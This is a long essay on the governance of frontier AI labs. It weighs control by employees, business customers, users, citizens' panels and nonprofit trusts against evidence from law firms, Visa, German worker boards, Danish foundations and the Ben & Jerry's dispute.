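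### Why lawyers own law firms

Hansmann thinks protection from underpayment is a more likely reason for professionals such as lawyers to own their firms than the incentive to work harder. After a lawyer has worked at a firm for some years, the firm knows how good she is but its rivals do not, so an outside owner could underpay her. He doubts the incentive explanation because a partner in a firm of 200 receives on average only a two-hundredth of what her extra effort brings in. Lawyers are also easy to supervise, because they record their time in six-minute units.

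But he concedes that senior staff at a manufacturer may have this problem more severely, and they rarely own the company. Ownership is easier for the partners in a law firm because they do similar work and can supply the little capital the firm needs. Investment banks were once partnerships too. Many turned to outside investors as they needed more capital, and Goldman Sachs, one of the last large partnerships, went public in 1999.

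The survival of law partnerships is weaker evidence for employee control than it looks, because professional rules in most of the United States bar outsiders from investing in them. Hansmann suspects that established lawyers defend these rules partly because the rules keep out competitors funded by investors.

McDonnell (2025), in *Lawyers’ and Law Professors’ Experience with Worker Governance*, argues that lawyers, bankers and consultants learn how to make employee control work where it is common, but nobody suggests it to new companies where it is rare. Hansmann had found this implausible because the lawyers who advise new companies own their own firms and must know the benefits. McDonnell replies that lawyers see themselves as professionals, not as workers. In law firms, only lawyers can become partners, and many junior lawyers never do. A lab that copied this structure would belong to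 its senior researchers, and the contractors who rate its models' answers would have no say.

### A lab by the same tests

Figures from Anthropic's public offering help to check these conditions. The company has about 5,300 employees, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). Some law firms are as large, so headcount alone does not rule out employee ownership.

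The staff do very different jobs, however. A salesperson whose bonus depends on a new model and a safety tester who wants another month with it will disagree about the release date. They also differ in wealth. The employees' shares were worth a reported $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, reports that at least 400 early hires have $100 million or more. According to Lichtenberg, each of the seven founders holds about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. A recent hire may have almost no vested shares.

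The capital condition fails by a wider margin. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the offering and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, well above the $518 billion in the earlier news report. That is about $27 million raised and $150 million committed per employee, whereas a law partner might put in a few hundred thousand dollars. The staff's $232 billion stake is about a sixth of the company, so buying the rest would cost them more than $1 trillion. They would also have to match new investment to keep their share from shrinking, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026).

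Some employees need protection more than others. Rival labs compete fiercely for the best-known researchers, who can leave whenever they like, though they would forfeit shares. Employees whose skills are in less demand are more vulnerable, but they would have less influence in any vote.

A company can avoid the capital problem by giving employees votes that they do not have to buy. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* proposes worker committees with a say in management decisions, and cites Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotech company that gave employees' shares ten votes each when it went public in 2021. Founders who still work at a company count as employees, though, so they may hold many of these votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a similar scheme that excludes the company's founders. Other employees receive Class E shares, which carry no right to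 profits and have votes only on a few matters, including some changes to the trust that elects most of the board.

### What German boards show

Economists long feared that giving workers even a few board seats would drive investors away. They reasoned that investors would build fewer factories if workers could claim part of the return on a factory after investors had paid for it. Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted in 1979 that worker directors would consume the firm's assets.

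In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2020) used a change in German law to study the effects of giving workers seats on company boards. German stock corporations have a supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the executives. Until 1994, nearly all of them had to give workers' representatives at least a third of its seats. A last-minute political compromise then abolished the rule for companies founded on or after August 10 of that year, unless they had more than 500 employees, and kept it for older ones. The economists compared companies founded in the two years before that date with those founded in the two years after. As a check, they looked for the same difference among limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed.

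Worker directors had no measurable effect on wages. The estimated increases ranged from 0.4 to 2.3 percent, and the simplest comparison ruled out an increase of more than about 4 percent. Investment did not fall. Companies with worker directors were estimated to have over 50 percent more fixed assets per worker, though this estimate is imprecise. Profits showed no clear change. A later study of Finland, which introduced worker representation in 1991, found similar results for wages and investment.

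This is good evidence that giving employees a minority of board seats would not deter investors from a lab. It is weaker evidence about employee control, because shareholders' representatives kept the majority throughout and most of the companies were small. At German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers elect half the board, and the chair, usually a shareholders' representative, breaks ties. Anthropic would fall under this rule if it were German, but the 1994 reform did not change the rule.

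Jäger and colleagues also did not measure harm to outsiders. Workers' representatives held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board while the company sold diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. They may not have known about the software, but if so, their seats did not give them the early warning that advocates of employee control expect. If worker directors do encourage investment, outsiders may have mixed feelings, since a frontier lab would spend much of the money on building more powerful models.

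### Letters, resignations and warnings

Employees have sometimes changed a lab's policy without any board seats or votes. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, which it dropped in 2025.

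Later protests achieved less. In May 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees, roughly 5 percent of its staff, signed a letter against military contracts. TIME reported three months later that they had received no meaningful response. Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, recalls senior managers insisting in 2026 that Google would not give in to the Pentagon. He took his case to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and drew up a framework that nobody evaluated. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Department of War named Google among eight companies with agreements covering AI on classified networks.

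A Google director left in June over the contracts (Collins 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). The contracts were still in force in October, when the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over them (Biddle 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Competition probably explains part of the difference from 2018. With so many companies willing to do the work, refusing would have lost Google business without depriving the Pentagon of much.

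Other employees have asked for the right to warn people outside the lab. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers that worried them involved no crime. They asked labs to stop punishing criticism, to set up an anonymous channel to the board and regulators, and to accept public disclosure if other channels failed. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped those terms after Vox reported on them.

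In 2025 California passed a law that meets some of the letter's demands. It protects employees who work on critical risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. It does not protect employees who go to the press.

Such rights avoid the problem Hansmann considers decisive for owners, because one employee can report a danger without persuading 5,000 colleagues. But they work only if somebody outside the lab has the power and the will to act on the report.

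### Whose interests employees would serve

Employees with valuable shares also have a reason to keep quiet. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Anthropic's founders sold nearly $2 billion of shares in its public offering, according to *Anthropic's IPO Made 5,100 Employees Paper Millionaires* (Faisal, 2026). When OpenAI's staff threatened to quit over Altman's dismissal in 2023, a large sale of their shares was pending.

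The formula for shareholder votes shows roughly how much this matters. In the earlier example of a $10 billion precaution at a $1 trillion lab, an employee with $44 million in shares would lose $440,000. She would vote for the precaution if she valued a stranger's loss of a million dollars at about $22 or more of her own money. That threshold was half a cent for a small saver and about $170,000 for a founder with 40 percent, so employees should be much easier to persuade than a dominant founder. But $440,000 is a lot to give up for a danger that may never materialise, and an employee who wants to keep it can easily convince herself that the danger is small.

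Many people join labs because they worry about AI, and that worry may influence them more than their shares do. This protection is fragile because managers decide whom to hire and fire. If employees controlled the board, managers would in effect choose who votes on their own overseers. Employees also bear few of the losses that AI may impose on other people, such as bookkeepers who lose their jobs. The Collective Intelligence Project supports giving staff more power but warns that they may not act in the public interest when a small elite stands to gain so much.

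Wealth can also make employees more independent. Someone who has sold $40 million of shares can afford to resign in protest or speak to a journalist. Palazzolo raises the possibility in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that many will simply leave. The lab would then lose some of the people best able to challenge its managers.

### When AI does more of the work

Employees' informal power depends on how hard they are to replace, and labs are trying to have AI do more of their work. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop" by having AI do the research that produces better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If the plan succeeds, a walkout that would have crippled a lab in 2023 might only slow the lab down.

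Fewer people would also be in a position to object to a project or report it. A project that once needed fifty engineers might need three and a large number of AI agents. Those three would be powerful, and they might agree more easily than 5,300 people do, but outsiders would have to trust a very small group.

Employees who want board seats or stronger legal protection have reason to press for them soon, while labs still need their work. Formal rights could outlast their bargaining power, but if only current employees can vote, the company will determine who votes by deciding whom to keep.

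## The case for users and customers

A lab that replaced most of its staff with AI would still need customers. Hansmann's examples suggest that customers come to own a firm when it has market power over them, when they cannot easily leave, or when they cannot judge what they are buying. A student unhappy with one chatbot can open another in a minute, but an insurer that has built its claims system on a lab's model may have to retest the whole system before switching.

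### How easily customers can leave

Keen users of chatbots do not seem locked in to one product. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 170 active users, 82.4 percent of whom had used at least two chatbots in the previous six months. The average was almost three. The survey recruited mainly through Reddit and professional networks, so it probably overstates how readily most people switch. Habit matters even in this group. People whose first chatbot was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who came to it from a competitor.

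Many businesses also buy from more than one AI lab. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many labs' models, commonly use several models at once. App developers who buy through such a marketplace presumably want to be able to switch, so they may not be typical. But many of Anthropic's own customers can also cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to its prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). They may have reason to, since *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) describes companies growing alarmed at their AI spending.

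Anthropic is trying to keep customers by offering lower prices to businesses that commit to a minimum spend over several years. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted business still to deliver, less than the $16.3 billion it earned in the previous six months. Lock-in is therefore limited so far, although a lab that owes cloud companies fixed sums for years has a strong motive to increase it. Market power is also limited while several labs compete. Both problems would get worse if one lab pulled far ahead.

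### Quality that users cannot check

People who ask a chatbot about a drug dose usually don't know the answer, so they would struggle to notice a mistake. They also cannot see whether the lab has switched them to a cheaper model or whether an advertiser's money influenced a recommendation. False answers were among the most common complaints in the survey by Awan and colleagues. A business can protect itself better by testing a model on its own records and repeating the tests after each update.

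The best argument for consumer ownership is that it protects customers who cannot judge the quality of what they buy. But the farmers Hansmann describes gave up their fertiliser cooperatives once they could check what the fertiliser contained. Independent tests and compulsory disclosure might likewise let users judge the quality of chatbots, and would cost far less than buying a lab.

### How the banks took over Visa

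The closest precedent for control by business customers is Visa, which began as Bank of America's BankAmericard. *Think of it as Money* (Stearns, 2007) explains that the banks licensed to issue the card distrusted the arrangement because they expected Bank of America to open branches in their territories if the law ever allowed it, and it could then have revoked their licences.

The system was also breaking down. When a cardholder bought something from a merchant who used a different bank, the merchant's bank owed the cardholder's bank part of the fee it charged the merchant. It could base the payment on its average fee, which nobody could audit, so the cardholder's bank might get almost nothing while bearing the risk that the cardholder would not pay. Bank of America could punish cheating only by revoking the offender's licence, which it was unlikely to do to a large bank that kept deposits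 with it.

In October 1968, Dee Hock, who managed the card programme at a Seattle bank, persuaded the licensees to investigate the whole system themselves. He later recalled that they found losses of hundreds of millions of dollars. Bank of America resisted giving up control, but the licensees could have left together to start a competitor or join the rival network, Interbank. In 1970, Bank of America and its roughly 200 full licensees formed a new company that they owned jointly.

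Its rules dealt with several of the problems of collective ownership. A bank's votes and fees depended on how much card business it brought in, and no bank could sell its membership. Each of eight regions had a director, the smallest banks elected another, and changing the bylaws required approval from 80 percent of the board. Merchants and cardholders also used the network but had no votes. Hock said he had wanted to include both. The banks objected to including merchants because merchants might have voted to cut the fees they paid.

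### Business customers as owners of a lab

Some of a lab's customers have the same worry as those banks. A company that sells a coding assistant built on Claude depends on Anthropic for the model and also competes with Anthropic's own coding assistant. Joint ownership would give such a company some protection.

But each bank gained when others joined, because a card is useful only if merchants who use other banks accept it. Companies that buy access to Claude gain little when others buy it too, and many are direct competitors. They are also more numerous and varied than the banks were. Sacra, a research site, counts more than 11,900 customers that spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic. Customers as different as a hospital, a games studio and a hedge fund would disagree about what the lab should build next.

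Visa's system of votes by volume would also concentrate votes in a few companies. McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, reports that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. About 48 percent of revenue came through its cloud partners, chiefly Amazon and Google. If the votes went to these resellers, companies that already invest in Anthropic and supply its computers would hold nearly half the votes.

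The hardest problem is again raising capital. Visa issued no shares and paid for its work out of members' fees. Kahn estimates that Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to cloud companies, not counting deals to lease chips. Split equally among the 11,900 large customers, that is about $40 million each, and some of them spend little more than $100,000 a year. A customer that can leave next month would have to give up that freedom and take on part of the risk of these commitments.

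Customers could more easily own something smaller than a frontier lab. The Collective Intelligence Project suggests that cooperatives build shared parts of the AI industry's infrastructure, and cites the Associated Press, which newspapers founded as a cooperative in the nineteenth century. Hospitals might jointly own a medical model adapted from one that is free to download. They would have similar needs and could afford it. However, owning the model would give them no more control over the frontier labs.

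### Why the banks gave up ownership

MasterCard sold shares to the public in 2006. Hansmann attributes this to the threat of antitrust action, which arose because many of the same banks owned both MasterCard and Visa. In its *Request for Member Approval* (2007), a presentation to its member banks, Visa argued that restructuring would speed up decisions, give it access to capital and help it deal with legal problems. Independent directors would take 10 of the 18 seats on the new board. According to Quartz's *What is Visa*, Visa's public offering in 2008 was one of the largest in American history at the time.

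Digital Transactions, a trade publication, called merchants' lawsuits perhaps the biggest reason for the change. The merchants alleged that the way the networks set card fees amounted to price fixing. An independent company that sets a fee is only setting its own price, but when thousands of competing banks own the company, its customers can accuse the banks of running a cartel. A lab owned by its largest business customers would invite the same accusation if it charged their smaller rivals more.

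The cooperative still lasted more than 35 years and built the world's largest card network. It protected the banks from Bank of America, as they had intended, but did not protect the merchants they had kept out.

### A billion voters

Ownership by consumers would be much harder to organise. More than a billion people use AI, and they want different things from it. Parents may want strict filters that would hinder a crime novelist, and people who use a chatbot for free would vote to charge subscribers more. Hansmann regards a democratic government as essentially a consumer cooperative. On that view, a government could act for users, but a lab's users live in many countries.

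From 2009 Facebook promised to follow the result of a user vote on its policies if at least 30 percent of users took part. In December 2012 it held a vote on changes that included abolishing these votes. About 668,000 people took part and 88 percent of them opposed the changes, but Facebook had around a billion users, so turnout was below 0.1 percent and the company went ahead. Like small shareholders, most users had little reason to study the proposals.

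Users also lack the money to finance a frontier developer. If a billion people split Anthropic's cloud commitments equally, each would owe about $475, and many of them have never paid for a chatbot.

Policyholders were useful owners of the life insurers Hansmann describes, even though they barely supervised them. But they all wanted the insurer to be able to pay when they died, and a lab's users have no single interest as strong as that. If users owned a lab, its managers would probably end up in charge. Stearns quotes Chuck Russell, who succeeded Hock at Visa, on why he liked a board of at least 25 people: "they'll never accomplish anything". Russell also deliberately put rival banks on each committee. If Visa's managers could keep control from bankers this way, a lab's managers could easily keep it from a billion users who don't know one another.

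### When users want fewer safeguards

Even a well-run user cooperative might not protect outsiders. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, content filtering and false answers were common frustrations across chatbots, and people were drawn to xAI's Grok partly by its content policy. Some filters are clumsy, and removing them would hurt nobody. But users notice refusals without seeing the crimes they prevent, so a user-owned lab would be under steady pressure to refuse less.

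However, a safeguard may mean only a few refused answers a month for each user, so users, like the small shareholder who would lose $100, can be considerate of others without giving up much. They would still have to believe that the danger was real, and they would know less about it than the lab's staff.

### Asking the public

Labs have also asked the public for advice without giving it any control. Anthropic trains its models partly on a constitution, a written list of principles that the model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. In a 2023 experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults, chosen to be roughly representative, to write a new constitution. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their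 own.

The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution that overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. They trained one small model on each version. The models did equally well in language and mathematics tests, and people who compared them rated them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias across nine social categories, including age and disability. The exercise did not bind Anthropic, which later used one principle from it, about respecting disability rights, for its Claude 3 models.

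OpenAI's democratic inputs programme, also launched in 2023, gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of consulting the public. One team had about 500 Americans discuss difficult requests with a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. The chatbot drew out the values behind each person's answer, and participants then judged which values were wiser. The ten projects produced methods and prototypes, and OpenAI had said beforehand that the results would not be binding. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in several countries and revised parts of the document that describes how its models should behave, but it chose which suggestions to accept.

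These exercises show that ordinary people can produce rules a lab can use, but governing a lab would be harder. Anthropic dropped statements that divided the participants, whereas a board often has to decide such questions. Both companies asked participants how a chatbot should behave, not whether the company should build or release a more powerful model.

### A committee drawn by lot

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to give the public real power over a lab without requiring the public to buy it. The lab would issue a golden share, which can outvote all other shares, to a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. A committee would run the trust, and its members would be either a representative sample of the public drawn by lot or people elected by stakeholders. The paper also suggests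 that a lab could set up an oversight board. A group drawn by lot would choose the board's members from a list of nominees, who might be put forward by state governors, for example.

Choosing members by lot avoids several of the problems with user ownership. Members need no capital, and the group is small enough that each vote matters, which gives them a good reason to study the question. The sample would also include people who never use AI.

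But somebody has to decide which country or countries to draw the sample from. Members would depend on the lab for much of their information, and they would rotate out while managers stayed. Existing citizens' panels are only limited evidence that such a group could run a company. The Collective Intelligence Project praises Belgium's permanent citizens' council as effective and popular, but that council serves the country's small German-speaking region and sets the agenda for assemblies that advise a parliament.

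The project's own version of the golden share is narrower. An outside organisation would hold it and could use it only in emergencies, to stop specific violations of the lab's mission. Investors might accept this more readily than a share that outvotes them on everything, and a committee of amateurs would have fewer decisions to make. The committee would still need to hear about a violation in time to stop it, perhaps from an employee with a protected right to report it.

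No frontier lab has given such a committee a vote. The prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 describes special classes of shares for its trust, founders and employees, but none for its customers.

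## The case for a nonprofit or trust without a financial stake

A billion users could not run a lab together, and most of them cannot check the answers it gives them. Hansmann's theory of contract failure, which he set out in 1980, holds that patrons in this position may do best to deal with a firm that has no owners.

His clearest example is a charity such as Oxfam. A donor pays Oxfam to feed a family in a distant famine and never learns whether the food arrived. If investors owned Oxfam, they could deliver little or nothing and keep the money, and donors who expected this would stop giving. The donors could in theory own the charity, but they are scattered and many give only once, so they could not supervise it. A nonprofit is instead bound by a nondistribution constraint, a rule that it may not pay its surplus to the people who control it. It can pay salaries and earn more than it spends,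 but any surplus has to go into its work. The people in control cannot keep the money Oxfam would save by cheating its donors, so donors have less reason to fear being cheated.

The theory also covers buyers who can see what they are getting but cannot judge its quality. A nursing home can save money by sedating its residents, and visiting relatives may notice only that the residents are calm.

Managers who have no chance of profit need another reason to do the job well. Hansmann thinks they find one in pride, professional standards and belief in the organisation's goals. These motives are weaker than money, but they can guide managers when financial incentives don't conflict with them.

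### Whether nonprofits deserve more trust

*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the American Business Law Journal, argues that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. Managers who cannot take home profits can still benefit by working less. Good care takes effort as well as money, so the manager of a nonprofit nursing home also gains by providing bad care. Relatives can compare prices but not quality, so competition drives prices down until every home offers only the minimum. The nonprofit form doesn't help relatives identify honest managers either, because dishonest managers can also adopt it, and those who are inefficient give up even less by doing so. On this view, nonprofits exist mainly because some people want to run them.

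The argument assumes that managers care only about income and leisure, whereas Hansmann assumes that some of them care about the work. Research on nursing homes mostly supports him. A 2009 review in the British Medical Journal covered 82 studies comparing nonprofit and for-profit homes. All the significant differences in quality favoured the nonprofits in 40 studies and the for-profit homes in only three. The homes may have had different kinds of residents, so legal form may not explain the whole difference.

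Neglect by a frontier lab's managers might make the lab safer if it slowed the development of more powerful models, but not if it led to careless testing.

### People who buy nothing

The nondistribution constraint helps famine victims as well as Oxfam's donors, even though the victims do not pay Oxfam and cannot check its accounts. This suggests it could also protect people outside a lab, including those not yet born. But famine victims have donors who care about them and will stop giving if they lose faith in the charity. A lab's investors want a return and its customers want answers, so hardly anyone pays on the outsiders' behalf. OpenAI's early donors did, but the lab came to need far more money than they could give.

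In *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* (1982), Ira Ellman objected that the theory of contract failure applies much better to donors than to customers. Distrustful donors give a charity a practical reason to become a nonprofit, but outsiders cannot put the same pressure on a lab. Competition is therefore unlikely to push labs towards nonprofit control, so a founder has to choose it from conviction or a government has to require it.

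Removing the financial stake leaves other motives for harm in place. A nonprofit hospital could dump its waste in a river and spend the savings on its patients. People with no financial stake in a lab could release a dangerous model out of ambition, curiosity or a wish to please users. For this reason, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and the trust at Anthropic each have a stated purpose beyond serving customers. Mission guardians are the directors and trustees who hold control to protect such a purpose and have no claim on profit.

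At these labs the constraint applies only to the guardians. Oxfam has no shareholders, but a lab's guardians oversee executives and staff who may own valuable shares in a company that investors expect to make them money. Many of the people who carry out the guardians' decisions therefore have a financial reason to cheat outsiders, even though the guardians themselves do not.

### Purpose in place of shareholders

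Cathy Hwang and Dorothy Lund, two American law professors, think contract failure no longer explains where nonprofits appear. Their paper *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025) points out that nonprofits control the brewer Carlsberg, the chocolate maker Hershey and the furniture company IKEA, although customers can easily judge beer, chocolate and chairs. Their summary, *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025), adds the opposite case of dentistry, where patients struggle to judge the work but most practices are for-profit.

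Some companies do well even though no shareholders watch the managers. One explanation is that a shared purpose can replace much of what shareholders do, by giving managers a direction, motivating staff who believe in it, and giving employees and customers a standard by which to criticise the managers. People have to believe that the purpose is sincere, which is easier when the company visibly gives up profit for it. A company without shareholders also has nobody who can push it towards a more profitable aim.

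The theory suits a lab whose staff joined because they worry about AI. But a purpose gives better direction when it is specific. Managers at Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company, could tell whether their milk came from cows treated with growth hormone, which the company opposed. "The long-term benefit of humanity" gives much less guidance, because one researcher may sincerely believe it requires a faster release and another that it requires a pause. Employees who believe in a purpose may also side with the managers against the guardians, as nearly all of OpenAI's staff did when the board fired Altman.

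Hwang and Lund argue that nonprofits can be more stable, citing figures that show about 0.9 percent of for-profit American hospitals closing each year, compared with about 0.2 percent of nonprofit ones. But nonprofits can also survive through inertia. Nonprofit savings banks spread in the early nineteenth century because depositors did not trust owners with their money, and Hansmann notes that they remained common long after regulation and deposit insurance had removed the danger. In *Control Without Ownership* (2026), Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios, who produced the hospital figures, call nonprofit governance relatively weak because the fortunes of the people in charge depend less on whether the organisation meets its goals.

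In *Is It Really About Purpose?* (2025), Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg reply that accounts like Hwang and Lund's often oversimplify what nonprofits do with the companies they control. Many of these nonprofits want a company mainly for its profits.

### Companies that foundations own

Denmark is the best place to study such companies. A Danish founder who has no suitable heir, or who wants to keep the business independent, can leave a controlling stake to a foundation. Hwang and Lund cite an estimate that Denmark's roughly 1,400 enterprise foundations account for more than 70 percent of the country's stock market value and about half of its research and development. The largest controls Novo Nordisk, which makes insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy.

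In 2004, Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose compared companies listed on the Copenhagen stock exchange and found that those controlled by foundations did about as well as those controlled by investors. If companies needed profit-seeking owners, the foundation-controlled ones should have done badly. The measures included Tobin's Q, which divides a company's market value by the cost of replacing its assets, so a high figure suggests good management. Thomsen and Hansmann reached the same conclusion in 2013.

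Thomsen and Hansmann then looked for the reason by comparing just over a hundred foundation-owned companies with one another, using data from 2003 to 2008. Companies did better where the foundation kept more distance from them, for example by having different people on its board. The researchers suggest that distance leads a foundation's directors to judge the company by its results, as an outside owner would.

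The Danish evidence is good evidence that a company need not decline without profit-seeking controllers. But Hansmann warned that the results might be peculiar to Denmark, and founders may be more likely to leave a company to a foundation if it is already thriving. The studies also measured profits and market value, so they cannot show whether outsiders fared any better.

### Living on dividends

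Eldar and Ørberg (2026), in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, distinguish companies that a nonprofit controls to earn income from those it controls to keep them committed to a mission. Hershey is in the first group. A charitable trust holds about 80 percent of its votes and spends the trust's share of the profits on a school for low-income children. According to Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, the trustees would breach their duty if they appointed directors who put other goals ahead of Hershey's profits. The Novo Nordisk Foundation spends its dividends on medical research and humanitarian work, so it also does more good when the company earns more.

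The Danish foundations and their companies' other shareholders both want profit, so they have little to fight about. A nonprofit or trust that oversees an AI lab is there partly to stop a lucrative model if it is too dangerous, and every such decision would cost the shareholders money. The Danish studies show that a foundation can oversee a profitable company, but not that it will make the company give up profit, or what happens to the company if it does. American patients and politicians complained for years about Novo Nordisk's insulin prices, although a charitable foundation controlled the company.

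A nonprofit or trust that owns shares in the company it oversees has mixed motives. OpenAI's foundation has a large stake in the company, so it loses money when it blocks a model. That gives investors some protection but also gives outsiders a reason to worry. A trust without shares avoids this conflict, but its trustees have only their sense of duty to motivate them.

Some companies with a mission, such as Patagonia (outdoor clothing) and Mozilla (the Firefox browser), avoid the problem by having no outside investors. A frontier lab needs too much capital to do the same.

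### Guardians who do too little

Most critics expect trustees to be timid. Approving a release pleases almost everyone they deal with, while blocking one means facing a founder who disagrees, investors who may withhold the next round of funding, and employees whose shares may lose value. A lab can't pay trustees for results, because nobody can measure the benefit to humanity. Good decisions may even look foolish afterwards, because a disaster that the trustees prevented looks the same as one that was never going to happen.

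Trustees also depend on managers for information. A trustee with another full-time job may see months of testing in a short summary written by people who want to launch the product. In the United States, state attorneys general are supposed to supervise charities, but Hwang and Lund find that these officials generally lack the resources and the incentive to do it carefully. Fried and Reiter cite a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, which concludes that a drift towards profit at these labs may be inevitable.

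Defenders can point to judges and central bankers, who make unpopular decisions without a financial stake in them. But these officials have support and oversight that most guardians lack. Judges publish their reasons, and higher courts can overrule them. Central bankers have large staffs of their own and usually an inflation target that anyone can check. Guardians would probably do better with independent technical staff, direct access to test results and a duty to publish their reasons.

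Even brave guardians may achieve little if they control only one lab. Fried and Reiter point out that labs without guardians will quickly take any profitable business that a guarded lab gives up. Refusing such business would do more good if the lab were well ahead of its rivals, or if the refusal led a government or other labs to act.

### The Ben & Jerry's dispute

Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard Law School, accept that guardians may do too little but think people have overlooked the danger that they will do too much. Guardians who answer to nobody may both harm investors and bring about the opposite of what they want, a combination that Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". Their main example is Ben & Jerry's.

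Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to promote progressive causes. By 1999 its shares had fallen nearly 50 percent from their peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought it. Unilever agreed to an unusual board, on which it filled two seats and independent directors held the other nine. The independent directors chose their own successors, and only they could remove a fellow independent director. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The independent directors had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and could block uses of the trademark that they reasonably thought would damage it.

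For two decades the directors and Unilever kept their disputes private. The directors say they stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, after its chief executive proposed this in 2008. At times they also considered suing Unilever.

The public conflict concerned Israel, where the businessman Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream under licence since the late 1980s. He also sold it in territories that Israel has held since 1967. Around 2014, activists began pressing the board to end those sales, and Anuradha Mittal, who became its chair in 2018, took up the issue. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the territories and would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of where they live, so leaving the territories probably meant leaving Israel too.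 The chief executive added to the announcement that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel, but the directors told NBC that this was not their position.

At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him, giving him ownership of the business the directors had tried to end. The settlement gave him everything he needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories, including the Hebrew brand name.

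They sued Unilever the following month and settled in December. Unilever agreed to give $5 million to human rights groups and to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers, later promising to spend $2 million a year on the almonds for at least ten years. A disagreement about which groups should receive the $5 million contributed to another lawsuit in 2024. In 2025 Unilever moved Ben & Jerry's into a separate company, Magnum, which imposed a nine-year term limit that forced out Mittal and two colleagues. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

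### What one ice cream company can prove

The dispute certainly harmed Unilever, but Fried and Reiter probably overstate how much. They note that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement. But Unilever also published disappointing results that week, and the fall was due to rising commodity costs, according to the news report they cite. A report they cite on the chief executive's departure also mentions a failed takeover and the arrival of an activist investor. The New York state pension fund sold its holding in protest, but the holding was worth $111 million, less than a thousandth of Unilever's value. The paper discloses that Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes.

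The directors' plan arguably backfired, since they made Zinger's position permanent. But the settlement did not give him the English trademarks, so the directors partly succeeded if their main aim was to keep the famous name out of the territories, even though they failed to stop the sales.

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies where self-appointed guardians can override investors whose interests sharply conflict with the mission: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ben & Jerry's went 21 years without an open break. At OpenAI, most of the directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats within days. Anthropic has had no such crisis. Although two of the three arrangements failed, three companies are too few to show how common failure is. Even if only one such company in five would ever have a crisis like these, at least two in a group of three would have one about 10 percent of the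 time. Fried and Reiter do not claim that such guardians always fail.

In both failures, the guardians started a fight that they lacked the practical power to win. The Ben & Jerry's directors could announce the end of a licence, but Unilever controlled the business and could give it to Zinger. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the staff stay without him. Fried and Reiter conclude that investors face less risk if they can remove the guardians, though they accept that this power would also weaken the guardians' ability to protect society. The same facts could also support giving guardians clearer powers and better advice about the consequences of using them.

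Fried and Reiter doubt that investor-appointed directors would have caused either crisis. They are probably right, but such directors would also have been less likely to act for the mission. Nobody has collected the evidence for a better comparison, which would examine how often ordinary boards defeat their own aims and how much harm to outsiders guardians prevent in years without a public crisis.

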